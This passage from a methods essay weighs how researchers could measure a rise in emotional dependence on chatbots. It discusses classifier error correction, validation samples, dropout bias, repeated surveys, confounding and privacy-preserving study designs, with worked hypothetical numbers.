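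A stable classifier causes much less trouble. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, shows that if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the false flags cancel out when researchers compare two samples. The measured change is then the real change multiplied by

sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 0.79 here. The rise would look like 0.79 percentage points instead of 1, and each repeated cross-section would need about 7,300 people instead of 3,800.

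Classification errors are more damaging when researchers follow individuals. If the classifier's errors are independent from one year to the next, and people move in and out of dependency as they did in the panel of 1,950, about 46 percent of the people flagged only in the second year would not be newly dependent. Most of that group would be false alarms, and the rest would be people who were already dependent but whom the classifier missed the year before. Requiring flags in several different months would remove many chance errors, but not repeated ones. For example, the classifier might flag a novelist every month for drafting love letters with a chatbot.

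Existing detectors may fall well short of 99 percent specificity. The best detector of emotional dependence that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored 0.784 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found. In their test sets, one message in five was a real case, compared with about one in 70 in the full data. If both shares were 78.4 percent and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about one flag in six would be correct in the full data. The true figure is probably better, because half of the negative examples were deliberately difficult ones that contained other signs of reliance. None of the detectors found the one example of compulsive returning.

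OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of concerning conversations. Tolerating them is sensible when deciding whether ChatGPT should respond more carefully, since an unnecessary kind word does little harm, but it is a poor basis for counting people.

### Validation samples and fixed classifiers

Researchers can correct a total if they know the classifier's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

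true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 2,580 flags per 100,000 users, the corrected share is (0.0258 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 2 percent. If specificity had slipped to 98 percent and the company still used the old figure, a true share of 2 percent would be "corrected" to 3.2 percent.

The company therefore needs a new validation sample each year, a group of users whose true status it establishes in another way, such as a careful interview. If it checked 1,000 people who were not dependent, its estimate of specificity would be so rough that it would have only about a 42 percent chance of detecting the rise, even with flags for an unlimited number of users. To raise that chance to 80 percent, it would have to check about 2,500 non-dependent people each year. It would also have to check dependent people to measure sensitivity.

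These corrections can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged substance misuse in 12.8 percent of nearly 3,000 UK police logs. Adjusting for errors found by human reviewers lowered the estimate to 5.0 percent.

Pinterest has people label a random part of the sample its model labels, because error rates measured on a more convenient sample may not apply. This is harder with private conversations than with posts, because a chatbot company would need volunteers for its validation sample, and its classifier might be more or less accurate for volunteers than for people who refuse.

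Pinterest also keeps the same version of its model when it can. If the measured rate jumps, staff relabel the same posts and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real. According to Dobi and colleagues, collecting more labels does not help if the labels are poor.

A chatbot company that deletes old conversations cannot relabel them with a new classifier, but it could run the old and new classifiers on the same current conversations for a month or two before switching. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by applying one classifier to a full year of stored, user-rated conversations.

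An unchanged classifier can still become less accurate when conversations change. Phang and colleagues note that long conversations produce more false positives if one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. If 1 message in 1,000 triggers a false flag, about 1 percent of ten-message conversations and 1.5 percent of fifteen-message conversations will be falsely flagged. A 50 percent increase in length, like the one on Copilot, would falsely raise the share of flagged conversations by about half a percentage point.

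Questionnaires need the same consistency. *Mental health of the adult population in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of surveys, treats identical study designs and outcome measures as essential for judging change. If a study asks "Do you depend on a chatbot?" one year and "How much do you depend on a chatbot?" the next, researchers cannot tell whether the answers differ because people changed or because the wording did.

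### People who refuse or leave

Studies based on volunteers can end up with too few people to detect small changes. Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users kept 439 of its 1,182 participants, or 37 percent. If 2 percent of those who remained were dependent, that would be about nine people. A panel of 439 would have only about a 26 percent chance of detecting a rise in dependency from 2 to 3 percent. To finish with 1,950 people at the same retention rate, researchers would have to start with about 5,300.

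Recruiting more people does not help if dependent users are more likely than others to refuse to take part or to leave the study. The true share of dependent users rises from 2 to 3 percent in every row of this table.

| Who takes part | Share in first survey | Share in second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally likely to take part | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| New volunteers each year; dependent people join at half the usual rate | 1.0% | 1.5% |
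| Panel; people already dependent at the start join at half the usual rate | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Panel; people dependent at the end stay at half the usual rate | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Panel; people dependent at the end stay at twice the usual rate | 2.0% | 5.8% |

Selective refusal can make the rise in dependency look smaller or larger, depending on the design. In the fourth row, dependency appears to fall even though it rose by half. Increasing the panel to a million people would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this bias.

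A difference of this size is plausible because heavy Character.AI users were less likely to return, but researchers cannot know the direction of the bias in advance.

The company can help by publishing flag rates for people who joined, refused and left. If it flagged 2 percent of everyone it invited but only 1 percent of those who joined, researchers could give flagged participants about twice as much weight. That would correct the total only if the flagged people who joined resembled the flagged people who refused. Weighting also cannot make up for a small sample, because doubling the weight of nine participants doesn't add data from anyone else.

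Researchers can find more dependent participants by inviting flagged users at a higher rate, then giving them less weight in the totals to correct for this. Pinterest uses a similar method to choose posts for labeling, which increased the share of rule-breaking posts in its samples by 6 to 11 times. With the hypothetical classifier above, 160 flagged participants would include about 100 dependent people, while a random sample would need 5,000 participants to include as many. Researchers should still invite many unflagged users, to find people the classifier missed and to avoid revealing through an invitation that the company flagged someone.

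### Why months matter separately

If dependency takes six months to develop, a four-week trial of new users will miss it even with a million participants. Two surveys a year apart can detect a rise, but they cannot distinguish a steady increase from a temporary spike around the time of the second survey. *Methods of nutrition surveillance in low-income countries* recommends at least three data points for detecting a trend.

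Following one person requires more. Suppose someone answers a dependency questionnaire every month, and each score on its five-point scale has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. After T monthly surveys, a straight line fitted to the scores has a slope with a standard error of

0.3 × √(12 / (T(T² − 1)))

The table compares this error with a real increase of 0.1 points a month, or 1.2 points over a year.

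| Monthly surveys | Standard error of the slope, in points per month | Real increase divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 4.0 |

After three months, ordinary fluctuations hide the increase. After a year it is clear, and the number of other people in the study makes no difference. With real scores, it would probably take longer to detect an increase, because a divorce or an illness can raise someone's scores for several months in a row.

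A large panel also needs a strict threshold for deciding that someone is getting worse. If nobody in a panel of 10,000 changed, about 230 people would still have slopes more than two standard errors above zero. With a threshold of three standard errors, about 13 would. After 12 surveys, the stricter threshold would identify about 84 percent of people whose scores really rose by 0.1 points a month.

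Extra participants can partly make up for less frequent surveys when the aim is to measure a total. *Sampling strategies to measure the prevalence of common recurrent infections* calculates this trade-off for illnesses that come and go over a year. In a low-risk population, a study with 12 visits per person instead of 52 needs 1.9 times as many participants, and one with four visits needs 4.8 times as many. But adding participants cannot show the order of events in one person's life.

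### Why size does not establish cause

Suppose a chatbot offers an optional companion mode that has no effect on dependency. One user in ten goes through a breakup during the year. Of those users, 60 percent turn on companion mode and 11 percent become dependent, whether or not they use it. Among everyone else, 20 percent turn it on and 1 percent become dependent.

Overall, 2 percent of users become dependent, but the rate is 3.5 percent among people who use companion mode and 1.5 percent among people who don't, because breakups are more common in the first group. The company would still find this difference with a billion users, perfect classifiers and no privacy noise. Adjusting for breakups would remove it, but only if the company knew about them, and there may be other causes nobody thought to record.

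If the company assigned companion mode at random to consenting users, about 2 percent of each group would become dependent, and the false link would disappear. Such a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to finish in order to detect a real difference between 2 and 3 percent. OpenAI and MIT's trial had an average of 109 people in each of its nine conditions, so 2 percent would be about two people per condition. The French trial planned for 8,000 people to finish, which would be just enough, but it lasted only 28 days.

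### The methods compared

The table assumes that each study counts people instead of conversations, keeps its measurements consistent and runs for a year unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Net rise from 2% to 3% | Individual trajectories | Cause | Rare groups | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate summaries | Easy to detect on a large platform | No | No | Good for totals, if false flags are few | Researchers see no conversations, but the company holds them |
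| Account tracking inside the company | Easy to detect | Yes, if tracking starts at sign-up | Only if the company also assigns features at random | Best coverage | Weak against the company, hackers and courts |
| Randomized trials | About 3,800 finishers per group to detect a difference | Only for the length of the trial | Yes | Few dependent people | Consent, but researchers may hold very sensitive records |
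| Long-term surveys | About 1,950 finishers, if dropout is not selective | Yes, with frequent surveys | Weak evidence | Few people, who may be likelier to leave | Consent, and no need for conversations |
| Donated histories | Poor, because donors are unusual | Very detailed, including the past | Weak evidence | Good if researchers recruit them | Consent, but the greatest exposure for donors and people they mention |
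| Differentially private panels | Easy with one planned count | Only as planned counts of people who changed | No, unless combined with a trial | Possible for a few planned counts | Strong for published results, but someone holds the histories |
| Secure aggregation on phones | Feasible if enough phones take part | Only as planned counts | No, unless combined with a trial | Possible, but heavy users may be missing | Histories stay on the phone |
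| Randomized response | About 150,000 users per survey at ε = 1 | Only as planned counts, with much more noise | No, unless combined with a trial | Poor | Strong even against a dishonest server |
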